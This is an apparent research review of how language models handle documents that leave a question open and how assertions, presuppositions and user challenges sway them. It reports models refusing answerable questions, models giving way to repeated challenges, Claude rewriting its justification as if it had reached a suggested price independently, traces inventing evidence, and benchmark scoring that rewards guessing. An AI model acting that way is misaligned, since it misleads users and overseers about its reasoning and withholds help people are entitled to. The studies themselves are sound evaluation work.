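Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. This is sensible for a model that can't detect gaps in its own information, but the user can still get a wrong answer. Someone who meant the 2016 film will get the wrong name from a model that has information only about the 1967 one.

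Stating this rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify when ambiguity prevents an answer. Tang and colleagues also cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly but answer it anyway in ordinary use. If that holds for documents too, better detection alone won't produce many more abstentions.

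### Does the text contain enough to answer?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the text in a prompt sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille settles it. A model whose training data never mentioned Paris, Texas, would treat the first sentence as sufficient.

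Their best classifier was Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt that contained one worked example. For each question and text, it did the following:

1. It listed the smaller questions that a reader would have to answer first, including any about hidden assumptions.
2. It answered each of them from the text.
3. It used those answers to label the text sufficient or insufficient.

Gemini agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult cases when given a worked example, and on 87.0% without one. Checking only whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched the human labels in 80.9% of cases.

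Joren and colleagues also had models answer what appear to be the same 115 questions. The table shows how often each model abstained or answered incorrectly; the remaining replies were correct.

| Model | Sufficient text: abstained | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
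| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained much more often when the text was insufficient, so they were responding to whether it was sufficient. But they still answered 27% to 50% of the questions with insufficient text, and every model except GPT-4o got most of those answers wrong.

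As a classifier, Gemini 1.5 Pro made about eight mistakes in 115 cases, so it must have correctly identified at least about 44 of the 52 questions with insufficient text. When it had to answer those 52 questions, it abstained on only 26. The comparison isn't perfect, because the classifier's prompt guided it through the problem. A model can also sometimes answer correctly from parametric knowledge, but Gemini got only 5 of the 52 right, so this accounts for little of the gap.

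These models are from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. There are also so few questions that each one shifts a rate by about two percentage points.

### A much-repeated result about added context

*Sufficient Context* is also a source for the claim that adding an insufficient text makes models abstain less. The figures usually cited for this claim compare prompts with and without retrieved text. With retrieved text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

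These figures don't support the claim by themselves, because they combine texts that have enough information to answer the question with texts that don't, and a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, where 77.4% of the texts had enough information.

Another result in the paper does support the claim for one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it was given no retrieved text. On the questions whose retrieved text was insufficient, it answered 41.2% correctly when given that text, so the text must have lowered its abstention rate on those questions from 100% to at most 58.8%.

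The answers in that 41.2% were correct, so this wasn't necessarily a failure. Joren and colleagues found that an incomplete text can fill a gap in what the model already knows, and that some questions have so few possible answers that guessing often works. They therefore advise against abstaining every time a text is insufficient, and combine the label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer.

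Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the valve report alone is insufficient, but adding the note "The pressure test failed" would presumably make the prompt sufficient, whether or not the note is true, because it supplies a plausible answer. They deliberately allow a sufficient text to contain a wrong answer, because a deployed system has no answer key. A system that used this label to decide when to abstain could therefore answer on the basis of an unsupported note.

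### Making a document defective on purpose

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models had answered correctly and altered the question or its documents so that a careful reader should decline to answer. This rules out the possibility that the original question was too hard. They used six kinds of defect, shown here with invented examples for the valve file.

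| Defect | Version for the valve file |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The report describes two tests and then says "the test failed" |
| Contradiction | The summary lists the pressure test as failed and a table lists it as passed |
| Missing information | The sentence naming the failed test is gone |
| False premise | The user asks which test failed, but the report says both passed |
| Wrong level of detail | The user asks for the whole plant's failure rate, but the report covers one valve |
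| Opinion or prediction | The user asks which valve looks better |

Each defect came in three strengths. At the lowest strength, a competent reader could still answer, so these cases tested whether a model refuses too readily. At the other two, the right response was to refuse.

Four language models wrote the altered versions, following a catalogue of 176 instructions. The researchers kept a version only if all four models approved it. A human expert then checked a sample and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. The final sets had 1,600 questions with one passage each and 1,506 with ten passages each, up to five of which were relevant.

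The test covered more than 30 model variants, which were prompted to either answer or give a code for what was wrong. Refusal accuracy is the share of defective cases in which a model refused *and* gave the right code. With one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With ten passages, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%.

Refusal accuracy counts a refusal with the wrong code as a failure, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that models answered more than half of the defective questions. With one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse in 4.3% of the cases where it should have. But its codes were right 54.1% of the time, and it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. A model that refuses nearly everything will catch nearly every defect, so a low rate of missed refusals isn't good evidence that a model can tell open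 documents from conclusive ones. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (r = −0.78).

When the models gave the wrong code, it was often "missing information". This mistake could send a user looking for a missing appendix when the real problem is that two entries conflict. Actual missing information was the easiest defect for the models to identify, and they almost never identified a wrong level of detail.

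The models rarely expressed doubt, either. When Muhamed and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, more than 73% of the responses gave the maximum, although only 40% to 69% were right. Larger models weren't consistently better at refusing. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled between its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, while its answers got slightly worse. Qwen 1.5's refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size.

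Listing the refusal codes in the prompt also warned the models that a document might be defective. An ordinary user gives no such warning, so these results probably overstate how often the same models would abstain without one. The models date from 2025 or earlier. None of the six defects combines a document that lacks an answer with a note that asserts one, so the test measures how models handle open documents when no assertion is present.

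It also used only text. If the valve report is an illegible scan, the model must recognise that it can't read the inspector's mark before it can recognise that the question is open. A note naming the pressure test could influence both steps, so that the model reports seeing a tick beside "pressure test". An experimenter could test this by blurring the mark in stages and asking the model at each stage, with and without the note, what the box shows. A model that reported the mark as illegible and then relied on the note would be making a much smaller mistake than one that claimed to have read the mark.

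### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering may not help a model notice a gap. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets covering six kinds of situation in which a model should abstain. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites it for the finding that reasoning models are less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable.

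Sathyanathan and colleagues' own experiment tests whether models challenge false claims that a user takes for granted, and it uses no documents. Its roughly 13,000 claims cover health, science and general knowledge, and each is true, false or mixed. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile. Each claim appears in five requests that presuppose it more and more strongly.

The last column shows how often the models failed to challenge false claims at each strength. The ranges run from the best to the worst of six models with reasoning turned on.

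| Strength | What the user writes about the Sphinx | False claims left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks the model to check whether it is east of the Nile | 15–21% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and asks for more information | 21–31% |
| Unequivocal | Says this is widely accepted, and asks for further evidence | 24–37% |
| Writing request | Cites credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 30–50% |
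| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 37–70% |

Averaged over all five strengths, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged. This average includes the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so it understates how often false claims go unchallenged when a user is insistent. But the last two strengths ask for a piece of writing that supports the claim, so some of those replies may reflect compliance rather than acceptance. The unequivocal version is a better measure of the presupposition's own effect. Compared with the neutral question, it raised the share of unchallenged claims by 8 to 15 points, depending on the model.

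Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, and every model challenged more false claims with it. The effect was different on mixed claims, which are the closest to an open question because the right response is neither to agree nor to disagree. The next table compares accuracy with reasoning off, or at its minimum for GPT-5 Mini, and with reasoning on.

| Model | False claims: off | False claims: on | Mixed claims: off | Mixed claims: on |
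|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The three models that most often stayed neutral on mixed claims without reasoning did so less often with it. Both Qwen models improved by two points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models take sides more often in general, which explains the drop. The higher scores without reasoning may therefore partly reflect vague replies, which count as correct when a claim is mixed.

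The scores for mixed claims are less certain than the others. Only the health claims include mixed ones, and a language model judged all the replies. It agreed least with human judges on neutral replies, and that comparison covered only true and false claims. A mixed claim also isn't quite an open question, since a model that knows the subject can say which part is true.

Even so, it makes sense that reasoning would help more with false claims than with mixed ones, because it gives a model another chance to recall a fact and correct the user. With the valve report, there is no fact to recall, so reasoning can help only if the model uses it to establish that the report leaves the question open, and then tells the user so.

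Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 reasoning traces from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B in which the model ended up supporting a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty. In most of those cases, it then made small factual errors while collecting evidence for the claim and built a confident conclusion on them. In 43% of the 240 traces, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often such uncertainty led a model to correct the user.

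## Do models rely on an assertion more when they are unsure?

A model may rely more on an assertion when it has a weaker preference among the possible answers. This hypothesis is consistent with a model expressing doubt in its reasoning and then supporting a false claim anyway. If it is right, assertions should have the most effect when a document leaves the question open, as the valve report does by giving a model no reason to prefer either test.

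### The same push from different starting points

The hypothesis is easiest to state in log odds. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the asserted answer before it reads the assertion, and q the probability afterwards. Then

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + s,

where s is the push from the assertion. A note that is right 80% of the time deserves a push of log 4, or about 1.39, which multiplies the odds by 4. The table applies this push from four starting points.

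| Probability of the pressure test before the note | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 points |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 57% | 32 points |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 21 points |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 4% | 3 points |

A model that is undecided between the two tests moves 30 points, and one that is 99% sure of the leak test moves 3. (The rise from 25% is slightly larger than the rise from 50% because there is more room above it.)

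The effect on the model's answer is more abrupt. If a model names whichever test it assigns the higher probability, this note changes its answer only when the pressure test's initial probability was between 20% and 50%. Below 20%, the note raises that probability, but the model still names the leak test, so an experimenter who counts replies sees no effect.

Bayes' rule requires the same pattern, since a note should multiply the reader's odds by a factor that depends on how reliable the writer is, not on what the reader believed beforehand. Following notes more often when unsure is therefore not necessarily an error. A model does make an error if the factor it uses is too large at every starting point, or is larger just because the model is unsure. Suppose a model moves from 1% to 4% after one note and from 50% to 95% after another by the same writer. The first note multiplied its odds by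 about 4 and the second by 19, so the model treated the writer as more reliable when it was less sure of the answer. If anything, the second factor should have been smaller than the first, because a question that is hard for the model may be hard for the writer too.

Measuring shifts in percentage points can't reveal this error, because even a perfectly rational reader shifts more when unsure. Comparing different models doesn't help much either, because they can differ in how far they trust an assertion as well as in how sure they were before reading it. In Zhu and colleagues' label experiment, the most and least accurate models accepted unlabelled assertions about equally often.

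### When a document contradicts the model's own answer

Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval*, a benchmark from 2024, tested how readily six models follow an altered document. For three of the models, they also compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer. They used nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, and did the following with each:

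1. They asked the question without a document and recorded the answer. Where a model exposed token probabilities, they also recorded the average probability of the answer's tokens.
2. They took a document that contained the right answer and altered that answer by degrees. They multiplied a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved a year by up to a century, or turned "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".
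3. They asked the question again with the document in the prompt and recorded whose answer the model gave.

When the model had been right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document in 31% of cases, GPT-4o in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 63%. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, the six models followed it in 79% to 90% of cases. These models are more than two years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

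In the three models whose confidence was measured, a model gave the document's answer more often when its own answer was less probable. This held for all six kinds of question, but the strength of the relation varied. When a model's confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the rate of following the document fell by 4.5 points for the kind of question with the strongest relation and by about 1 point for the kind with the weakest. Confidence mattered more for dates than for news. The models could hardly have known the news without reading the articles, so their confidence about it may have reflected little knowledge.

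Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to ten equal bands of confidence, which can't show whether the push stayed constant. If it did, the curve would fall most steeply near complete confidence. The top band, from 90% to 100%, combines answers at odds of 9 to 1 with answers at 999 to 1, and the same document should affect these very differently. The questions also differed in more than the models' confidence. For example, a model may be unsure about an obscure village and also have good reason to trust a document about it.

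Models were also less likely to follow a document whose value was further from the truth. A model would already consider a dose ten times too high unlikely, so if a document's assertion raised the odds of any value equally, that dose would remain unlikely. This protects against gross errors, but it can't help with the valve note, because a failed pressure test is as ordinary as a failed leak test.

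The researchers then used confidence to choose between the two answers, keeping the one with the higher token probability. This improved accuracy for all three models tested, though the models also kept their own wrong answers somewhat more often. With the valve file, a model has no reliable answer of its own to keep.

### Confident, right, or both

Accuracy is a poor measure of confidence in these experiments, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Owusu and Feldman found that a model's resistance to an irrelevant number rose with its confidence, whether or not it was right, and that post-training changed this relationship. A confidently mistaken model should therefore resist a correct note as firmly as a well-informed model resists a false one.

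This distinction helps explain a result that seems to contradict the hypothesis. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models on 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Three users presented each statement. One claimed to know it was correct, another claimed to know it was incorrect, and a third said he didn't know. The model had to agree or disagree, and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It counted as holding its position if it gave the same verdict on the statement to both users who claimed to know.

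Six of the seven models held their position more often on statements they had misjudged for the neutral user than on ones they had judged correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse. Lee and Chowdhary suggest that models become rigid to compensate for a lack of confident knowledge, and compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know less about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

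However, the models' own confidence ratings in *AssertBench* mostly support the hypothesis. In six of the seven models, the average confidence given to the neutral user was higher for statements on which the model later held its position than for those on which it gave way. The averages were about 89% and 71% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but only 81% and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, with slightly higher confidence where it later gave way. The result for misjudged statements doesn't contradict this, because being wrong is different from being unsure.

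A model could also count as having held its position if it wrongly called a true statement false for the neutral user but called it true for both confident users. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate with either confident user than with the neutral one, so it must have corrected some of its mistakes even when the user said that the statement was false. The other models may also have corrected mistakes in some of the cases where they seemed to stick to them.

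For all seven models, confidence ratings matched accuracy least well when the user wrongly denied a statement. An assertion may change a model's confidence as well as its answer, so experimenters need to measure confidence before adding the assertion.

### Taking information away

If uncertainty makes assertions more effective, removing information from a document should too. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) includes a test of this. The study collected more than 350,000 product price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Cohen and Hage-Youssef work at McGill University, but Charles River Associates, a consultancy, hosts the paper on its website, and one of the sources in the experiment is a reputable consulting firm.

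Each model received a product brief and a suggested price, which the prompt attributed to an intern, a manager or the consulting firm. The suggestions ranged from the model's own earlier recommendation to prices that made no commercial sense, such as $10 for a product that cost $12 to make. The brief came in three versions: complete, with vague figures, or without the costs and the target profit margin.

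Both models gave less weight to less plausible suggestions, and a constant push would produce this pattern. Claude also gave more weight to more credible sources. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered mostly when the suggested price matched the model's own.

Making the brief vague or incomplete left the influence of the suggestion and its source largely unchanged. This counts against the hypothesis, though not decisively. Cohen and Hage-Youssef wrote even the complete brief to support a reasonable recommendation without dictating one, so the models may have been unsure of the price in every version. Removing the costs also doesn't guarantee more uncertainty, since a model can fill in typical costs and margins from what it learned in training. And a pricing strategist has to propose some price, so abstaining would not be sensible.

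The suggestion had its largest effect after the model had already stated its own preference by recommending a price. A single follow-up message that repeated the suggested price and its source often led Claude to adopt that price almost exactly. Claude then rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently, so a manager who read only the final reply would take it for a second opinion. A challenge may provide information that a first suggestion doesn't, because people tend to question answers they have reason to think are wrong, but a bare "Are you sure?" is weak evidence about the right price.

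When the suggested price was plausible but far from Claude's own recommendation, its replies after repeated challenges fell into two groups. Replies in one group matched the suggested price exactly, those in the other stayed near the original recommendation, and very few fell in between. This looks more like choosing between two answers than averaging them. Averaging would give a price in the middle, where people's estimates often fall in experiments on numerical anchoring. The split doesn't show that Claude's underlying confidence changed abruptly, because its replies would also switch abruptly if its confidence shifted gradually and it always gave the price it currently favoured.

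Responses to the extreme prices give some support to the idea that a definite figure in the document helps a model resist an assertion. In conversations where Claude had not yet given in, it still rejected $10 after repeated challenges 87% of the time, but rejected $160 only 19% of the time. The authors consider the two prices equally indefensible. The difference may arise because $10 directly conflicts with the $12 cost in the document, whereas rejecting $160 requires a judgment about what customers will pay. However, GPT-5.4 Mini resisted both prices about equally.

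### Can one true fact make a model too sure?

The hypothesis would be harder to apply if adding evidence could make a model more confident without making it right. Lathkar's April 2026 preprint, *Anchored Confabulation*, claims that this happens when a model receives one step of a longer chain of reasoning. Despite the name, this error differs from assertion anchoring because the added fact is true and nothing in the prompt asserts the final answer. A model that makes up the remaining steps is therefore confabulating.

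The main experiment used 160 questions that each require three linked facts. An invented example is "In what year was the founder of the company that made the valve born?", which requires finding the company, then the founder, then the year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received retrieved passages and zero to three verified intermediate answers. A program estimated the model's confidence from the wording of its reply, mainly by looking for hedges and counting specific names.

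Lathkar summarises the results in a score called parametric hallucination confidence (PHC). He sorted the questions by whether a retrieval system that searches a graph of linked facts gave a better answer than ordinary retrieval. PHC is the probability that the model sounds more confident on a random question where the graph system did better than on a random question where it didn't. A score of 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to which system did better. The table shows how PHC changed as he added facts.

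| Model and conditions | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, main experiment | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Sonnet, fuller measure of confidence | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Sonnet, no retrieved passages | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Haiku | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Haiku, fuller measure of confidence | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
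| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |

The preprint describes the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 as an increase in confident wrong answers, but PHC isn't a rate of wrong answers and can rise because a model sounds less confident on the questions it handles well. This explains part of Haiku's rise on the fuller measure, where confidence fell slightly on the questions that ordinary retrieval answered adequately. Lathkar also sorted the questions only once, before adding any facts, so a question stayed in the "graph did better" group even if the added facts let Sonnet answer it correctly. This makes the later columns hard to interpret.

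The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. One group had 99 questions and the other 61, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.04, about the size of the rise. The significance tests compare each score with 0.5, so they don't show whether the two scores differ from each other. The first fact raised the score in only two of the table's six rows. When Lathkar rescored the same replies with the fuller measure of confidence, Sonnet's score fell instead of rising.

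From this experiment he derives an "Anchoring Threshold Law", under which the number of facts that triggers the effect in a chain of n steps is

k*(n) = ⌊n / 3⌋,

or n divided by 3 and rounded down. It predicts no rise for two-step questions, a rise after one fact for three-step questions, a weaker rise after one fact for four-step questions, and a rise after two facts for six-step questions. The score for two-step questions was flat, at 0.682 and then 0.676. For four-step questions it fell from 0.672 to 0.649, which the preprint nevertheless lists among its confirmed predictions. Lathkar hasn't tested six-step questions. This leaves the rise for three-step questions as the only positive case, and he devised the formula to explain that rise. Many other formulas would fit one point as well.

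Even the starting pattern, in which Sonnet sounds more confident where ordinary retrieval does worse, is uncertain. The fuller measure gave 0.702 in the main system on the original 160 questions, but only 0.531 on 200 new questions from the same source, a result chance could easily produce. Lathkar attributes the drop to the very short reference answers in the second set, which made the replies harder to score.

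The retrieved passages themselves had a larger effect in the preprint. When Sonnet had passages to read, its measured confidence fell by 0.34 on questions where ordinary retrieval was adequate and by 0.27 where the graph system did better. If a model hedges slightly more when its documents are adequate, users can learn little from its tone about whether those documents answer the question. This result comes from one model and a measure based on wording, so it is only a reason for caution.

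### Testing the hypothesis on open documents

A direct test would need four versions of each file. Two would contain a report that leaves the question open, and two would contain a report that settles it in favour of the leak test. One version in each pair would also include the note naming the pressure test. The model would have to be allowed to abstain.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment resembles this design, but it has no brief that settles the price. Koneru and colleagues' climate test is also similar, but its models couldn't abstain.

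The results of such a test would need to be converted to odds. Suppose that, with open reports, the note raises the share of replies naming the pressure test from 15% to 72%, as in the earlier invented example, and that with conclusive reports it raises the share from 1% to 13%. In both cases the note multiplies the odds by about 15, even though the share rises by 57 points with open reports and only 12 with conclusive ones. If shares of replies roughly match the model's own probabilities, the model relied on the note equally in both cases. If the writer's reliability justified multiplying the odds by only 4, the model would be relying on the note too much, but the openness of the reports would not be the cause.

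The experimenter should also ask, for every file, which test failed and which test the report names as failed. A model can reasonably be unsure about the first question when the report leaves it open. But the report names neither test, so a model that has read it correctly should be close to certain of the answer to the second. If models rely on an assertion only when they are unsure, the note should change many answers to the first question and almost none to the second. If it changes answers to both, the model's uncertainty about the valve can't be the whole explanation.

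## Why do models behave this way?

Uncertainty may explain when an assertion has the most effect, but not why a model that is free to abstain gives the asserted answer instead. There are four main explanations for this: models may have learned the conventions of written text, post-training may have taught them to answer from the prompt, tests may have rewarded guessing, or the computation inside a model may favour words already in the prompt. These explanations can all be true, because a model still needs some computation to carry out a habit it learned in training.

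### How assertions work in ordinary text

In 1978, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation in terms of a common ground, which is everything the speakers take for granted while they talk. We can picture it as the set of situations they still treat as possible. An assertion is a proposal to remove every situation in which it is false, and if nobody objects, the speakers carry on as if those situations were ruled out. A reader of the valve report starts with two possible situations, one in which only the pressure test failed and one in which only the leak test failed. "The pressure test failed" removes the second.

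David Lewis described a related process, accommodation, in 1979. Suppose somebody says that "the crew kept the gauge from the failed pressure test". The sentence is about a gauge, but it makes sense only if the pressure test failed. On Lewis's account, listeners who don't object start taking the failure for granted as soon as they hear the sentence.

Both accounts assume that somebody could have objected. The inspector finished his report before the note existed, so his silence about it isn't agreement. Stalnaker also distinguishes accepting a claim for the sake of a conversation from believing it. The user who asks which test failed wants to know what happened to the valve, and a claim that merely went unchallenged may not help her.

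A model could pick up these conventions just by learning to predict text. If the second line of a training document is "The pressure test failed", later lines will usually be consistent with it. For example, they might mention that someone ordered a new seal "because of the failed pressure test". A model that treats the failure as settled will predict such lines better than one that treats it as an open question. Documents sometimes contradict themselves, but writers often signal this with words such as "in fact" or "we now know".

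If this explanation is right, models should adopt fewer assertions when nobody seems to vouch for them. Zhu and colleagues' label experiment fits this prediction, since GPT-5.5 mostly ignored the same sentence when it came after "Example:". The evidence for accommodation is weaker. A listener who accommodates presuppositions should accept them about as readily as plain statements, but presuppositions were not among the most effective wordings in Du and colleagues' experiment.

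A stricter test would train two small models from scratch, one on consistent documents and one on documents whose later lines often correct earlier ones without warning. If both models treated assertions as fact equally often, the consistency of ordinary text could not be the cause.

### Does a model consider what the writer knew?

An assertion is useful evidence because people generally don't make one without some reason to believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could be true. The usual explanation of this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with asserting the first.

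Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences. Eleven were open-weight models with up to 36 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers took 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a speaker called Robin add "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the first version most often, the second (Moore's) less often and the third least often. People rank the three in the same order.

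The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then adds her own comment, "but I don't believe that". This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. When the comment was "but that's okay", acceptance rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

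They could have made these judgments by considering what Robin knows and believes, or by applying a rule they had learned about such sentences. A listener who considers the speaker would use

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(speaker says the sentence | situation).

Bayes' rule applies here again. For the valve note, we compare how likely the mechanic was to write "the pressure test failed" if he had watched the test with how likely he was to write it if he had only been guessing.

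Zheng and colleagues had each model rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given each sentence. If a model had used the rule above, it would have excluded any situation in which it rated Robin's chance of saying the sentence as zero.

Most models didn't do this. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models rated her as unlikely to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". When given that sentence, however, many of the same models treated her situation as a likely explanation for it. Across model families, they accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they should have excluded, and 27% to 58% when they reasoned first.

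Nearly all the models predicted that Robin would say the skywalk is not safe, which matched her belief but went against her evidence. If speakers assert whatever they believe, a reader of the valve note learns only that the mechanic believed the pressure test had failed, not whether he had any evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 reasoning traces. When the prompt gave no background, models rejected the sentence in 70% of traces by recalling Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. They never worked out what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. Traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is only supporting evidence.

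Models may treat a maintenance note the same way, recognising a factual statement without considering how the writer could have known it. This is an extrapolation, because the models had to judge whether Robin made sense, not whether the gate was closed. A more direct experiment would keep the valve note the same and vary only whether the mechanic was in the room during the test.

### Training to answer from the prompt

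In post-training, developers train a model on requests paired with good responses. Many of the requests contain a passage and a question that the passage answers. Developers of RAG systems also want a model to follow a current document instead of outdated knowledge stored in its weights. In both cases, the model learns that good answers come from the prompt.

An assertion is the easiest text for a model to use in an answer. Suppose a report doesn't specify which test failed, but the prompt also includes a note that reads "The pressure test failed." The note closely matches the question "Which test failed?", so the model has little to work out. To reply that the report doesn't specify the test, the model has to check the entire report and find no answer. An automatic grader that checked only whether the prompt supports an answer would also accept "the pressure test", because the note is in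 the prompt.

Post-training made models rely more on documents relative to users, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training objectives may favour authoritative sources. But if post-training were the main cause of adoption, models should adopt few assertions before it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning. The models answered factual questions, such as which country Tokyo is in, after a true statement about something else ("Paris is part of France") or a false answer ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

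| Model | Nothing added | True but irrelevant statement | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, before tuning | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after tuning | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before tuning | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after tuning | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, before tuning | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, after tuning | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

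The false answer lowered accuracy by 28 to 57 points before tuning and by 12 to 24 points afterwards, so tuning seems to reduce the drop by about half.

The irrelevant statement lowered the untuned Gemma's score more than the false answer did, so many of that model's errors can't come from adopting the false answer. A model that has learned only to continue text may not treat the question as something to answer. The false answer lowered Llama's score by 22 points more than the irrelevant statement before tuning and 18 points more afterwards. For Mistral, the difference was 16 points before and 17 after. On this comparison, tuning made these two models much less distractible but hardly changed the extra harm from the false answer.

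So post-training probably doesn't start the behaviour, at least in these small models. It could still matter more for documents that don't settle the question, because tuning can't help there by teaching a model to use what it already knows. To test this, a developer could tune two copies of a model, one only on passages that contain the answer and the other on a mix that includes passages that leave the question open. If both copies adopted assertions equally often, training on passages that always contain the answer would not explain the error.

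### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because guessing improves their test scores. The four researchers also published a paper on this problem in *Nature* in April 2026.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an answer with made-up content may still score higher than "I don't know" under its scoring guide.

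A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). Kalai and colleagues start from the confidence they want a model to have before it answers, t, and set the penalty at t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

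Suppose a benchmark asks which of the two tests failed, its answer key names one, and the model has no reason to prefer either. The table shows the expected scores.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess, or follow a note whose writer tossed a coin | Follow a note that is right 80% of the time | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

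If wrong answers aren't penalized, the best choice is to follow the note that is right 80% of the time. The note helps even more when there are more possible answers. If the question were which of ten parts failed, a random guess would earn 0.1 points on average, while following the note would still earn 0.8. Even if the note were uninformative, following it would score as well on average as any other guess.

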